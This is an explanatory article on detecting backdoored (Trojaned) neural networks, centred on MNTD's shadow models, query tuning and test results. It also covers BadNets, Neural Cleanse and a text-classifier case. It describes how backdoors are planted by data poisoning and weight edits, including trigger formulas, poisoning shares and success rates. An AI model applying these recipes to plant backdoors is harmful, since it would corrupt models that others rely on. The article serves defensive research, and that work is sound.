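# Detecting backdoored models from their outputs: MNTD, one-pixel signatures and how far they generalise

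## What is a backdoored model, and how can one be sought without knowing the trigger?

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model with a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Many papers use "Trojan" to mean the same thing. The standard example is the traffic-sign classifier in *BadNets* (2017). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a neural network to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart in pictures from a car-mounted camera, but they also trained it to label a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. They then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

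Anyone who downloads a trained network, or pays somebody else to train one, would like to rule out a backdoor before using the network, but the attacker chooses the trigger and keeps it secret. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the one-pixel signature and universal litmus patterns, all first proposed around 2019 and 2020, do not require knowing the trigger. In each method, the defender feeds chosen inputs to the suspect model and gives its outputs to a second classifier, which has learned from many clean and backdoored models and judges whether this one is backdoored.

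### How a backdoor gets in, and why testing misses it

Gu and colleagues inserted their backdoor by data poisoning. They copied some of the training images, pasted the trigger onto the copies, gave the copies the label they wanted, and trained the network on the original images and the copies together. The network keeps the architecture the customer specified, but its trained weights both classify clean images correctly and give images with the trigger the attacker's label. An attacker can also start from a finished model and change its weights without using the original training data.

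An attacker can plant a backdoor with very little poisoned data. Gu and colleagues assumed a dishonest trainer who controls everything. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker who doesn't know the model, can't see the training data and can only add a few examples to it. About 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 still produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

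That last figure is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. For the network with the yellow-square trigger, Gu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 90.3%. Its average clean accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor.

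A customer who checks the network on a held-out test set (labelled examples kept back from training) learns only its clean accuracy, because the test images contain no triggers. The attacker has reason to keep this accuracy high, since the customer would send back a model that failed the test. In the same researchers' experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, backdoors that turned one digit into another raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases the error fell. More test images of the same kind would not help. The customer also cannot try every possible trigger, because a 4-by-4 patch of black and white pixels can be placed on a 28-by-28 digit image in about 41 million ways, not counting grey levels or other shapes. The yellow-square network did lose some accuracy on speed-limit signs, scoring 82.9% against 88.3% for a network trained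 without the backdoor, but a customer who had no such network for comparison could not tell that accuracy had dropped.

Adapting the network to a new task may not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US signs and retrained only its last layers on Swedish ones. It then correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those carrying the trigger, while the same trigger lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor by only 2.5 points. However, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) report in their survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that retraining every layer nearly eliminates a basic backdoor of this sort.

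### Kinds of trigger and kinds of attack

The yellow square is a patch trigger: it replaces a few pixels and leaves the rest alone. A blended trigger is a faint pattern laid over the whole image, and Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon for one. A single formula covers both. For each pixel,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where x is the original value, Δ the value in the trigger pattern, and m a mask between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern overrides the image. A patch has m = 1 inside a small region and m = 0 outside it. A blended trigger has a small m everywhere. When Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, the paper that introduced MNTD, built blended backdoors to test their detector, the pattern supplied between 5% and 20% of each pixel.

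Attacks also differ in what the trigger does. In a single-target attack, any input with the trigger goes to one class of the attacker's choosing. In an all-to-all attack the trigger shifts every class to the next one, so that a triggered 3 comes out as a 4, a triggered 7 as an 8 and a triggered 9 as a 0. Gu and colleagues got this to work on more than 99% of triggered digits, with a clean error slightly below that of the honest network. (Their own "single target attack" is narrower than the later usage. It turns one chosen digit into another chosen digit and leaves the other eight alone.)

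### Where a defender can look

A defender can examine the model's inputs, its training data, or the model itself. STRIP, an input-level method, mixes each incoming image with several clean ones. If the prediction hardly changes across the mixtures, something in the image is overriding the rest, probably a trigger. This check has to run on every input for as long as the model is in use. Dataset-level methods search the training set for poisoned examples, usually by looking for unusual clusters in the network's internal activations. Someone who received only the model cannot use these methods, and they miss backdoors that were not introduced through the training set.

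Model-level detection classifies a whole model as clean or backdoored before anyone deploys it. Xu and colleagues consider it the most widely applicable of these options. That seems right for a downloaded model, because the user has no access to the training data and inspecting the model once takes less work than monitoring it for as long as it is in use.

### Reconstructing the trigger

One way to inspect a model is to try to rebuild the trigger from it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) relies on a difference between clean and backdoored models. Pushing images of every other class into class 7, say, takes a large change in a clean model, but only one small patch in a model with a backdoor to class 7. The procedure has three steps.

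1. Pick a class y as the possible target. Using a set of clean images, search by gradient descent for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise loss(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|. Here f is the model, the loss measures how far its output on the altered image is from class y, |m| is the sum of the mask values (in effect the size of the trigger), and λ sets how much smallness counts. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that over 99% of the images end up in class y.
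2. Repeat this for every class, which gives one candidate trigger, and one size, per class.
3. Look for a class whose candidate is abnormally small. Take the median of the sizes and each size's distance from it. Divide that distance by the median of all such distances, multiplied by 1.4826 (a constant that puts the result on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution). The result is the anomaly index, and a small candidate with an index above 2 marks its class as a backdoor target.

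The index was above 3 for each of six backdoored models and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The reconstructed trigger can also be used to weaken the backdoor. Wang and colleagues pasted it onto some clean images, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained each model, which reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in all six.

Wang and colleagues tested several conditions that the method depends on. One is that the trigger must be small compared with the change that a clean class requires. In a model for 43 kinds of traffic sign, a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, no longer stood out. The limit varied widely by model. They could still find triggers covering 39% of the image in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, but only up to 18% in the digit model.

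Most classes also have to be free of backdoors, because the test looks for classes that differ from the norm. It became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 sign classes had separate triggers. An all-to-all attack is harder still to detect, because no single pattern sends every input to one class, which is the kind of short cut the test looks for. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that searches each pair of source and target classes separately. In principle it should find ten short cuts among the 90 pairs of an all-to-all digit model, but they tried it only on a model with one backdoored pair.

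The method also requires more than two classes, so it can't be used on a spam filter or any other yes-or-no classifier. With only two classes, the two sizes compared in the third step are always equally far from their median, so both get an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however different they are.

Finally, the gradient search in Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights, though not all trigger reconstruction does. According to a comparison by Xu and colleagues, DeepInspect, a successor from the same year, needs only the model's outputs and generates its own substitute images, but still fails on all-to-all attacks and on two-class models.

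### Treating models as data points

The alternative is to train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, without looking for the trigger. The defender first trains a set of shadow models for the same task as the suspect model, some clean and some deliberately backdoored. The defender then sends the same set of inputs, called queries, to each shadow model and joins its outputs into a row. Ten queries to a ten-class model give a row of 100 numbers. The defender labels each row "clean" or "backdoored" according to how that model was trained, and fits a classifier, called a meta-classifier, to the labelled rows. To inspect the suspect model, the defender sends it the same queries and passes the resulting row to the meta-classifier, which returns a score.

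At inspection time, output-based detection needs only black-box access. The defender submits inputs and reads the probability that the model assigns to each class, without seeing weights or gradients. This is less access than Neural Cleanse needs, but more than many public services give, since they return only a label.

A model's outputs could reveal a backdoor that a test set cannot, because a test set reduces each answer to right or wrong, while a vector of probabilities holds much more information. The evidence for this predates the backdoor detectors. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues tested how much an outsider could infer about a network's construction by querying it. They trained 10,000 digit classifiers that differed in layers, training algorithm, training data and other attributes, discarded the weak ones, and fitted a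 "classifier of classifiers" to the outputs of 5,000 models. On 1,000 other models, with 100 queries each, it predicted twelve such attributes with an average accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 34.9% for guessing. With only the top label for each query instead of the probabilities, accuracy fell to 39.5%, barely better than guessing.

Oh and colleagues raised the average to 80.1% by optimising the query images together with the meta-classifier. They also made a single image that digit classifiers tend to label "1" if they contain a max-pooling layer (a common building block that shrinks the image) and "0" if they do not. The label correctly predicted whether the layer was present 94.8% of the time. They credit Ateniese and colleagues with training a classifier on classifiers earlier, in 2015, when that team used a decision tree to infer facts about training data.

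A backdoor is harder to infer than a pooling layer because the attacker wants it to stay hidden. Oh and colleagues also recognised that prediction becomes arbitrarily easy if the test models resemble the training models, so they added harder tests in which the two groups differed in chosen attributes. Generalising to unfamiliar models has remained a problem in this line of work. *DREAM* (2024), which also infers a network's attributes from its output probabilities, trains a meta-model designed to work even when the target's outputs come from a different domain than the training models' outputs. A backdoor detector could likewise fail on an attack or architecture that none of its shadow models had.

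Goldblum and colleagues grouped the three backdoor detectors of this type under the heading "trigger-agnostic detection". MNTD tunes its queries jointly with the meta-classifier, much as Oh and colleagues had done. The one-pixel signature records which single-pixel changes most affect a model's predictions, and universal litmus patterns are images optimised to draw different outputs from clean and backdoored models. The name fits the inspection, which doesn't require knowing or reconstructing the trigger. It fits the training less well because the defender has to invent triggers for the shadow models, which can reintroduce assumptions about what triggers look like. These detectors also give the defender only a score, whereas Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger that the defender can filter for or train away.

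### Reading the scores: AUC

Papers on these detectors mostly report results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lax. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

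Suppose a detector gives two clean models scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two backdoored models scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Of the four ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, the backdoored model scores higher in three (0.5 against 0.2, 0.9 against 0.2, 0.9 against 0.6) and lower in one (0.5 against 0.6), so the AUC is 75%. A tie would count as half. Perfect ordering gives 100%, and scores assigned at random give 50% on average. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It would still be 75% if all four were divided by ten, so AUC alone doesn't determine the score at which a user should reject a model.

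## How does MNTD turn a model's answers into a verdict?

Xu and colleagues first posted MNTD in 2019 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. It follows the general plan of shadow models, queries and a meta-classifier, with two additions. Jumbo learning generates a wide variety of backdoors for the shadow models, and query tuning finds inputs on which backdoored and clean models give different outputs.

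The defender needs black-box access to the target model and a small set of clean, labelled examples for the same task, but not the target model's own training data. In most of the experiments, Xu and colleagues gave the attacker a random 50% of the training set and the defender 2%. The attacker therefore had 30,000 images and the defender 1,200 for MNIST's handwritten digits, and 25,000 and 1,000 for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs in ten classes. A stock of 1,000 photographs is too small to train a good classifier, which is a reason to download one, but it is enough to train many mediocre shadow models. For each task, they trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models, plus 256 of each for validation.

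### Jumbo learning: inventing the backdoors

The clean shadow models all learn from the same small dataset and differ only in their random starting weights. The backdoored ones need triggers, and the defender does not know what the attacker's trigger looks like. Xu and colleagues therefore draw a new trigger at random for every backdoored shadow model. A single formula puts it on an image:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

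This is the earlier formula for patches and blends, except that t stands for the trigger pattern and the mask m is now always 1 or 0. The mask sets only the trigger's shape and position, while a separate number, the transparency α, sets how much of the original image shows through.

Suppose a dark pixel has x = 0.2, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the trigger has a bright value of t = 0.9. In an opaque patch, m = 1 and α = 0, so the trigger value replaces the pixel's and the result is 0.9. A pixel outside the patch has m = 0 and stays at 0.2. In a blend, m = 1 over the whole image and α might be 0.9, so the pixel becomes 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, a change that a viewer could easily miss.

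The attack's last two settings are the target label, which is the class that triggered inputs should receive, and p, the share of images to poison. For each backdoored shadow model, the defender draws all five settings at random and then poisons the small dataset much as Gu and colleagues did. Before training, the defender copies a share p of the images, adds the trigger to the copies, relabels them and adds them to the dataset.

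With 1,200 clean digit images and p = 0.1, the defender adds 120 triggered copies and trains on 1,320 images. Since p is a share of the clean set, triggered images make up only a third of the enlarged set even at p = 0.5, the largest value Xu and colleagues used.

Xu and colleagues also had to play the attacker, and trained 256 target models with patches and 256 with blends for each image dataset, along with 256 clean ones. They drew the settings from these ranges:

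| Setting | Target models with a patch | Target models with a blend | Backdoored shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Square of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, anywhere | Whole image | Whole image in 20% of cases, otherwise a square of 2×2 to 5×5 |
| Pattern | Each value random between 0 and 1 | Same | Same |
| Transparency α | 0 | 0.8 to 0.95 | Whole image: 0.8 to 0.95. Square: 0 in 25% of cases, otherwise 0.5 to 0.8 |
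| Target label | Any class, with equal chance | Same | Same |
| Poisoning share p | 0.05 to 0.5 | Same | Same |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that about 20% of the backdoored shadow models have a whole-image blend, 20% an opaque square and 60% a half-transparent square. The half-transparent square is the most common trigger in the defender's training set, although no attacker in the basic test uses it. Xu and colleagues ensured that no shadow model repeated the exact settings of a target model. But the attackers and the defender drew sizes, patterns, labels and poisoning shares from the same ranges, so the basic test measures how well MNTD detects new triggers of a familiar kind.

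The same formula works for other types of data. In one-second recordings of spoken commands, the mask selects a stretch of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. In records of electricity use, which a model learns to classify as homes or small businesses, it selects one to five hours.

Jumbo learning leaves out some attacks, because all its shadow models have single-target backdoors introduced through poisoned data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not describe every possible backdoor, and propose adding new kinds of trigger to the random draw as they become known. For attacks nobody has yet described, MNTD would still depend on the meta-classifier detecting backdoors unlike those it was trained on, which Xu and colleagues tested separately.

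### How the shadow models differ from the real ones

Because they learn from so little data, the shadow models are less accurate than the target models they stand in for. Clean shadow models reached 95.1% accuracy on digits and 39.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% and 61.3% for clean target models. The meta-classifier must therefore learn signs of a backdoor that also appear in more accurate models.

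In other respects, the shadow and target models were closely matched. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) used the code that Xu and colleagues released and listed its training settings in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. Shadow models train for 100 epochs on their 2% of the data, and target models train for 4 epochs on their 50%. For CIFAR-10, both come to 100,000 image presentations, excluding triggered copies. Both use batches of 100 images, so each model gets about 1,000 weight updates. In the basic tests, the shadow and target models also have the same architecture. A real attacker has no reason to train for the same number of steps as the defender's shadow models.

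### From outputs to a score

MNTD represents each shadow model by joining its outputs on k queries into one vector, which has k × c numbers for a model with c classes. Xu and colleagues used ten queries, so the vector for a digit classifier has 100 numbers. They found that performance was not sensitive to the number of queries.

Each position in the row has to hold the output for the same class on the same query for every model. For example, position 38 always holds the output for the eighth class on the fourth query. A meta-classifier trained on digit models therefore works only for digit models. A defender who wants to check a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes needs new shadow models and a new meta-classifier.

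Xu and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to read class probabilities. According to Qiu and colleagues, however, the released code reads logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Taking the logarithms of the probabilities recovers the differences between the logits, but not their overall level. A service that returns only probabilities therefore provides slightly less information than the code uses, and the defender would have to train the meta-classifier on probabilities too.

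The meta-classifier is a small neural network with two fully connected layers. It takes the row and returns a single number s, which should be high for backdoored models and low for clean ones. The defender trains it by adjusting its weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no classifiers, summed over all 4,096 shadow models. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability that the model has a backdoor. The loss is −ln σ(s) for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for a clean one. For example, a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the shadow model has a backdoor and 2.13 if it is clean.

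### Query tuning

In the simplest version, the defender generates ten random queries, records every shadow model's outputs once and trains only the meta-classifier. Xu and colleagues say that this works fairly well, but a backdoored model behaves like a clean one on most inputs, so ten random queries may reveal little. Query tuning adjusts the queries' pixels along with the meta-classifier's weights to reduce the same loss.

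This is possible because every step from query to loss is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the input causes a small change in the output that the defender can calculate. The query goes into a shadow model f, the output f(x) goes into the meta-classifier, and the resulting score s determines the loss. The chain rule multiplies the effects of the three steps:

∂loss/∂x = ∂loss/∂s · ∂s/∂f(x) · ∂f(x)/∂x

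The first factor is how the loss changes with the score, the second is how the score changes with the shadow model's output, and the third is how that output changes with the query's pixels. Summing over all the shadow models gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Ordinary training uses the same calculation to change a network's weights, but query tuning keeps the shadow models' weights fixed and changes the pixels.

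A made-up case with one pixel and two shadow models illustrates the gain. Suppose the clean model's output for some class is 1 + x and the backdoored model's is 1 + 3x, where x is the pixel's value, and the meta-classifier subtracts a number b from the output to get its score. At x = 0 both outputs are 1, so both models get the same score whatever b is. The best the meta-classifier can do is set b = 1, which gives each model a probability of 0.5 of being backdoored and a total loss of 1.39. Raising x lifts the backdoored model's output three times as fast as the clean model's, so gradient descent increases x. At x = 1 the outputs are 2 and 4. With b = 3 the scores become −1 and 1, and the total loss falls to 0.63. Both changes were needed, because raising x to 1 while leaving b at 1 would have kept both scores above zero.

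Xu and colleagues start each query as random noise from a normal distribution, then repeatedly update the queries and the meta-classifier's weights. They took the idea from Oh and colleagues, who first trained their meta-classifier on fixed queries for 200 passes, then alternated between updating the queries and updating the weights, 50 passes at a time.

The third factor in the chain rule requires the weights of f, which the defender has for a shadow model because they trained it. Inspection needs no gradients because the queries have already been tuned. The defender sends the same ten queries to the target model, joins the outputs and runs the meta-classifier once. The target model can therefore remain a black box, provided that it accepts arbitrary inputs. Tuned queries don't look like ordinary photographs or digits, and Oh and colleagues noted that submitting unnatural images may be unrealistic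 if the querying has to go unnoticed. This matters little for a downloaded model, but the operator of a hosted model could spot the inspection.

MNTD gives each model a score, and turning that score into a verdict requires a threshold. Xu and colleagues report AUC, which doesn't require a threshold, and their paper doesn't specify one. Qiu and colleagues found that the released code uses the median score of the models under test as the threshold, so it marks about half of any batch as backdoored, regardless of how many actually are.

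### What the tuned queries pick up

Xu and colleagues ran MNTD with and without tuning the queries. Without tuning, the AUC was as much as 30% lower. They tuned the queries on shadow models and measured the AUC on separate target models, so the improvement can't be due merely to the queries fitting the shadow models.

The tuned queries for digit models contain mostly small local patterns, so faint that Xu and colleagues had to magnify the contrast five times to make them clear in print. Xu and colleagues suggest that the patterns are small and local because most of the shadow models' triggers are. If so, the queries reflect the triggers the defender chose to invent. They don't reconstruct any one trigger, since the same ten queries have to work for thousands of backdoors with different patterns and positions, and MNTD never searches for the target model's trigger.

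It is less clear why ten such queries should expose a backdoor when none of them contains the trigger. Xu and colleagues' intuition is that backdoored and clean models must give different outputs on some inputs, most obviously those with the trigger. But those inputs need not include any of the ten queries, so the case for MNTD depends on how well the detector performs on models outside its training set.

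Research on other properties of networks gives some reason to doubt that tuning each query directly is the best way to find good ones. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) used the same basic design, with tuned inputs and a classifier that reads the outputs, but did not study backdoors. In one task, each network stores one picture of a piece of clothing and returns the picture's value at any point whose coordinates it is given. The classifier has to identify the kind of clothing. It was right 80.8% of the time with 128 tuned points and 85.6% with 128 random points. In another task, predicting how well small CIFAR-10 classifiers generalise, random synthetic images did about as well as tuned ones.

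Kahana and colleagues observed that the tuned images had low-level, almost adversarial patterns, and suspected that direct tuning overfits to peculiarities of the training models. They instead produced all the queries with one shared generator, a stack of linear layers that turns a short code for each query into the query. Because the queries share the generator's weights, each can adapt less freely. This raised accuracy on the clothing task to 87.7%.

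These results suggest that an MNTD detector might improve with better-chosen random queries, or with limits on how tuning can change them. They don't contradict the gain that Xu and colleagues measured, because the tasks are different and the synthetic images that Kahana and colleagues used had some structure, unlike plain noise.

### Learning from clean models only

Xu and colleagues also built one-class MNTD, which trains only on clean shadow models and flags any model that looks unlike them. It needs no invented triggers, so it would avoid the assumptions about them in jumbo learning.

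The training objective comes from Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2018), in *Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks*. They adapted the one-class support vector machine, an older method that looks for a boundary with nearly all the normal examples on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. With N clean shadow models and a score sᵢ for each, one-class MNTD minimises

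½ · ‖θ‖² + (1/ν) · (1/N) · Σ max(0, ρ − sᵢ) − ρ

over the meta-classifier's weights θ, the cut-off ρ and the queries. The last term rewards a high cut-off. The middle term penalises each clean model that scores below it, in proportion to the shortfall. The first term keeps the weights small, since otherwise the network could raise ρ without limit by multiplying all its scores.

The defender chooses a number ν between 0 and 1, which determines the cut-off ρ. Raising ρ by a small amount d lowers the objective by d through its last term, but raises it by d/(νN) for every model already below the cut-off. The two changes balance when νN models, a share ν of the total, lie below the cut-off. Chalapathy and colleagues illustrate this with nine scores from 1 to 9 and ν = 0.33, for which the best cut-off is 3.

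An input with a score below ρ counts as abnormal, whereas in the jumbo version high scores are suspicious. Chalapathy and colleagues set ν to the proportion of anomalies in their data. One-class MNTD has no backdoored models in its training data, so its ν is the share of clean shadow models that the defender is willing to let score below ρ.

The tuned queries also look different, with larger, digit-like shapes instead of local patterns. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the aim of fitting clean models as well as possible. The one-class version tunes queries to make clean models score consistently high, whereas the jumbo version tunes them to separate backdoored from clean models. This is a weakness of the one-class version because a backdoored model may also score high on an image that resembles an ordinary digit. In the experiments, one-class MNTD did well on some tasks and worse than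 guessing on others, and Xu and colleagues left the reason to future work.

### Adapting the queries to text

Query tuning changes pixels by tiny amounts, but words can't be changed this way because no word is slightly further from "good" in the direction a gradient specifies. Xu and colleagues met this problem with a network that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. In the basic test, the backdoored versions all respond to a random phrase of one or two words inserted at a random place, since blending doesn't apply to text.

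Most language networks begin with an embedding layer, which replaces each word with a list of numbers, 300 in this case. These numbers can change gradually, so Xu and colleagues tuned the queries as sequences of such lists. The tuned lists need not correspond to real words. To inspect a target model, the defender feeds them in just after the embedding layer and reads the output as usual.

Using the tuned queries requires white-box access to the embedding layer, though not to the rest of the network. A user who downloaded the model has that access, but a customer who can only type text into a hosted service does not. Transfer from shadow models to target models was also easier in the experiment because Xu and colleagues used a pretrained embedding layer and kept it fixed, so a given list of numbers meant the same thing in every model. If an attacker had trained a separate embedding, the tuned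 queries could have meant something different in the target model than in the shadow models.

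## How well did MNTD detect backdoors, including kinds it was not trained on?

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. They ran nine tests, each with 256 clean and 256 backdoored target models. The first four tasks each had one test with patches and one with blends, and the film reviews had one with inserted phrases. The backdoors worked, with average attack success rates of 89.9% for blends on CIFAR-10 and between 92.8% and 99.8% in the other eight tests.

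The table gives the AUC, in per cent, for both versions of MNTD and for Neural Cleanse, which looks for an abnormally small trigger.

| Target models | MNTD, jumbo | MNTD, one-class | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.77 | 61.63 | 92.43 |
| Digits, blend | 99.99 | 50 or less | 89.94 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 91.95 | 63.99 | 53.71 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 95.45 | 73.77 | 57.23 |
| Spoken commands, patch | 99.90 | 87.45 | 91.21 |
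| Spoken commands, blend | 99.83 | 85.91 | 96.68 |
| Electricity records, patch | 98.10 | 94.36 | Not applicable |
| Electricity records, blend | 99.98 | 99.98 | Not applicable |
| Film reviews, phrase | 89.23 | 50 or less | Not applicable |

The jumbo version of MNTD averaged 97.1% and scored below 90% only on the film reviews. For patches on CIFAR-10, MNTD ranked about one in 12 pairs of clean and backdoored models in the wrong order, compared with about one in 435 for patches on digits.

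Weak shadow models don't appear to explain the lower scores. Of the five tasks, film reviews had the smallest accuracy gap between clean shadow models (72.6%) and clean target models (74.7%), but also the lowest AUC. Spoken commands had a 17-point gap and an AUC above 99.8%.

The one-class version never beat the jumbo version and matched it only on electricity models with blended triggers. On digit models with patch triggers, adding invented backdoors to the training raised the AUC from 61.63% to 99.77%. MNTD therefore needs the invented backdoors on most of these tasks.

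### How fair was the comparison?

Apart from MNTD, Neural Cleanse is the only method in the experiment that was designed to judge whole models. It cannot handle the electricity and film-review classifiers because they have only two classes. Its results on CIFAR-10 were close to chance, but they may understate its ability. In *Model X-ray* (2024), which proposes another detector, Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 88.1% against patches on CIFAR-10.

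The two experiments used different networks, and those of Xu and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 61.3%, were unusually weak. By comparison, Pang, Zhang and colleagues, in *TROJANZOO*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences from December 2020, used clean CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies between 92.4% and 95.4%. (Their benchmark covered 15 defences, but MNTD was not one of them.)

Xu and colleagues also compared MNTD with three methods built for other tasks: the input-level method STRIP and two dataset-level methods, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. To get one score per model, they used Activation Clustering's score for the whole training set. For the other two methods, they averaged the scores of all training examples. They concede that comparing the results directly with MNTD's is unfair.

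The averaging is a particular handicap because, when the attacker poisons 5% of the data, fewer than one training example in twenty contains the trigger, so the average mostly reflects clean examples. Even so, Spectral Signatures reached 95.70% on film reviews, better than MNTD's 89.23%. All three adapted methods used the target model's training data, which MNTD does not need. The comparison shows that these methods are poor substitutes for a model-level detector, but it isn't evidence that they fail at their own tasks.

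### How many shadow models does it take?

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD with different numbers of shadow models, using patch backdoors on digits and CIFAR-10. They got good results with 128 clean and 128 backdoored shadow models, and the AUC kept rising as they added more.

The number of shadow models matters because training them takes up nearly all of MNTD's computing time. Each digit model took about 12 seconds on one graphics card, so the full set of 4,096 took about 14 hours, while 256 would take 51 minutes. Inspecting a target model then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. At these speeds, MNTD with the full set takes less total time than Neural Cleanse only after inspecting about 860 digit models. That might suit a site that hosts many models for the same task, but not someone checking a single model.

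Larger networks take more computation. The *Model X-ray* team trained half as many shadow models, 2,048 per task, on networks closer to those in common use, and preparation took 12 to 20 hours depending on the task. Qiu and colleagues object that a customer who outsources training could train a good network in about an hour, far less work than preparing MNTD. This objection is fair for a customer who has the full training set, but it is weaker for one who has only the small dataset that MNTD requires.

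### Backdoors unlike the invented ones

Xu and colleagues also tested the jumbo version on backdoors with kinds of trigger, goal or attack method that jumbo learning does not cover. The next table gives the AUC in per cent, with the basic results in the first two rows for comparison.

| What differs from the shadow models | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random settings, patch | 99.77 | 91.95 |
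| Only the random settings, blend | 99.99 | 95.45 |
| Five other trigger shapes | 96.73 to 99.93 | 89.38 to 97.57 |
| One altered pixel in each corner | 100.00 | 96.97 |
| All-to-all attack | 99.95 | 98.62 |
| Parameter attack | 99.99 | 98.87 |
| Latent attack | 99.07 | 92.78 |
| Source of the defender's images, patch | 98.82 | 83.41 |
| Source of the defender's images, blend | 99.57 | 93.78 |

**Trigger shapes.** The five shapes were an apple, a heart, a watermark, a diagonal pattern and marks in the corners. They cover many more pixels than the 5-by-5 squares in the training set. The apple was the hardest to detect on both datasets. But the detector's training did include some large triggers, because some of the shadow models had whole-image blends. Xu and colleagues also filled the new shapes with random pixel values, as they had the squares.

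They also tried scattered triggers on the other tasks. MNTD's AUC was 100% when the trigger set electricity use between 9 and 10 a.m. to zero on every weekday. It was 94.32% when the trigger put "yes" at the start of a film review and "oh" at the end, compared with 89.23% for random phrases. For spoken commands, it was 93.21% with a scattered trigger, compared with 99.90% for an ordinary patch. In these tests, every backdoored model for a task had the same trigger positions, so each result covers only one attack rather than a family of attacks.

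Against all-to-all attacks, MNTD scored at least 98.62% on both digits and CIFAR-10, and 100% on the electricity records, where the attack swaps the two classes. Neural Cleanse, which is poorly suited to these attacks, scored 51.46% on digits and 52.34% on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues could not get the attack to work reliably on spoken commands or film reviews, so they did not test MNTD on those.

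In a parameter attack, the attacker starts with a finished model and has no access to its training data. They choose the trigger's shape and position, and an optimisation algorithm generates a pattern that suits the model. They then reconstruct plausible inputs from the model, add the trigger to them and retrain the model on them. MNTD scored at least 98.87% on these attacks, while Neural Cleanse scored 53.12% on CIFAR-10 and no better than chance on digits.

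Some of the near-perfect result in this test could come from extra training rather than from the backdoor. A parameter attack trains the backdoored model further, and Xu and colleagues do not describe any matching extra training for the clean models. Qiu and colleagues later found that MNTD gives higher scores to models that have trained for longer.

**Latent attacks.** A latent backdoor stays inactive in a general model until a user adapts the model to a particular task. Xu and colleagues adapted the models before inspecting them, so their scores of 99.07% and 92.78% apply to backdoors that were already active. They did not test whether MNTD can find a latent backdoor before adaptation. This attack is more plausibly unforeseen than the others, because other researchers published it after Xu and colleagues had first proposed MNTD.

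On CIFAR-10, MNTD detected all-to-all and parameter attacks better than the small patches it had trained on, so unfamiliar backdoors are not always harder to detect. MNTD may be detecting some general effect that learning a second task has on a model, though Xu and colleagues do not establish what that effect is.

### Training the detector on different images

A defender may not have images from the same source as the attacker's. To test this case, Xu and colleagues trained the digit shadow models on USPS, an older collection of 16-by-16-pixel digits, which they enlarged to MNIST's size. For CIFAR-10 they used TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and picked ten matching classes by hand. TinyImageNet has no aeroplanes or horses, so they used rockets and camels instead.

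The digit scores hardly changed. For patches on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 91.95% to 83.41%, which roughly doubles the share of pairs of one clean and one backdoored model that MNTD ranks in the wrong order. The AUC for blends fell by less than two points. The patch result is respectable given that the hand-made match was as loose as camels for horses, but the drop is still the largest in the table, and it came from changing the defender's data rather than the attack.

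### What "unforeseen" leaves unchanged

Xu and colleagues accurately call the new triggers, goals and attack methods "unforeseen", but much else in these tests matched the detector's training conditions. In every row of the table, the shadow and target models for a task share an architecture, optimiser and learning rate. In all but the last two rows, the defender's and the attacker's images also come from the same dataset.

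A model from an unknown source would probably differ from the shadow models in architecture, training, data and attack all at once. Xu and colleagues tested different architectures separately, with AUCs between 81% and 90%, but did not combine several changes. The high scores therefore support only the claim that MNTD can detect new kinds of backdoor in networks otherwise much like its shadow models.

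### What other groups found

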